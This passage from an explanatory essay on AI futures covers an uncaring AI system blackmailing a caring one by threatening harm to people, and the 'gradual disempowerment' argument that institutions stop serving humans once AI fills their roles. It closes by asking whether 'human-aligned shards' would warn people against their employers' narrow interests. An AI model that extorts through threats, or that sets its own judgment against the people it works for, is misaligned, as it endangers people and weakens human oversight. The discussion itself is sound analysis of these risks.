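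A system that doesn't care about people can blackmail one that does by threatening to harm them. The caring system might give up most of its resources to prevent this, and if anyone carried out such threats, even on a small scale, the suffering could outweigh much of the good. A world of many systems would therefore need rules that protect the caring ones, but Forethought isn't sure that the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

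People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and each can weaken people's influence over the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to lobby a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes.

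People could lose influence through steps that each look reasonable. For example, a hospital replaces its nurses with an AI that makes fewer mistakes, and the patients are pleased. Years later the government cuts the hospital's budget, and no nurses are left to strike. Every AI involved may have served its user faithfully. Forethought warns that humanity might never choose its future, because competition could shape it even if nearly everyone wanted the same thing.

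Human-aligned shards would help here only if they responded to more than the wishes of the person giving instructions. A system that cared about people's freedom in general might notice that many sensible decisions were together leaving people powerless, and warn them while they could still act. A company's assistant with a strong but narrow loyalty to its employer would probably contribute to that loss of power. Even a system that saw the problem might be unable to stop it alone, because its employer could replace it with one that didn't object.
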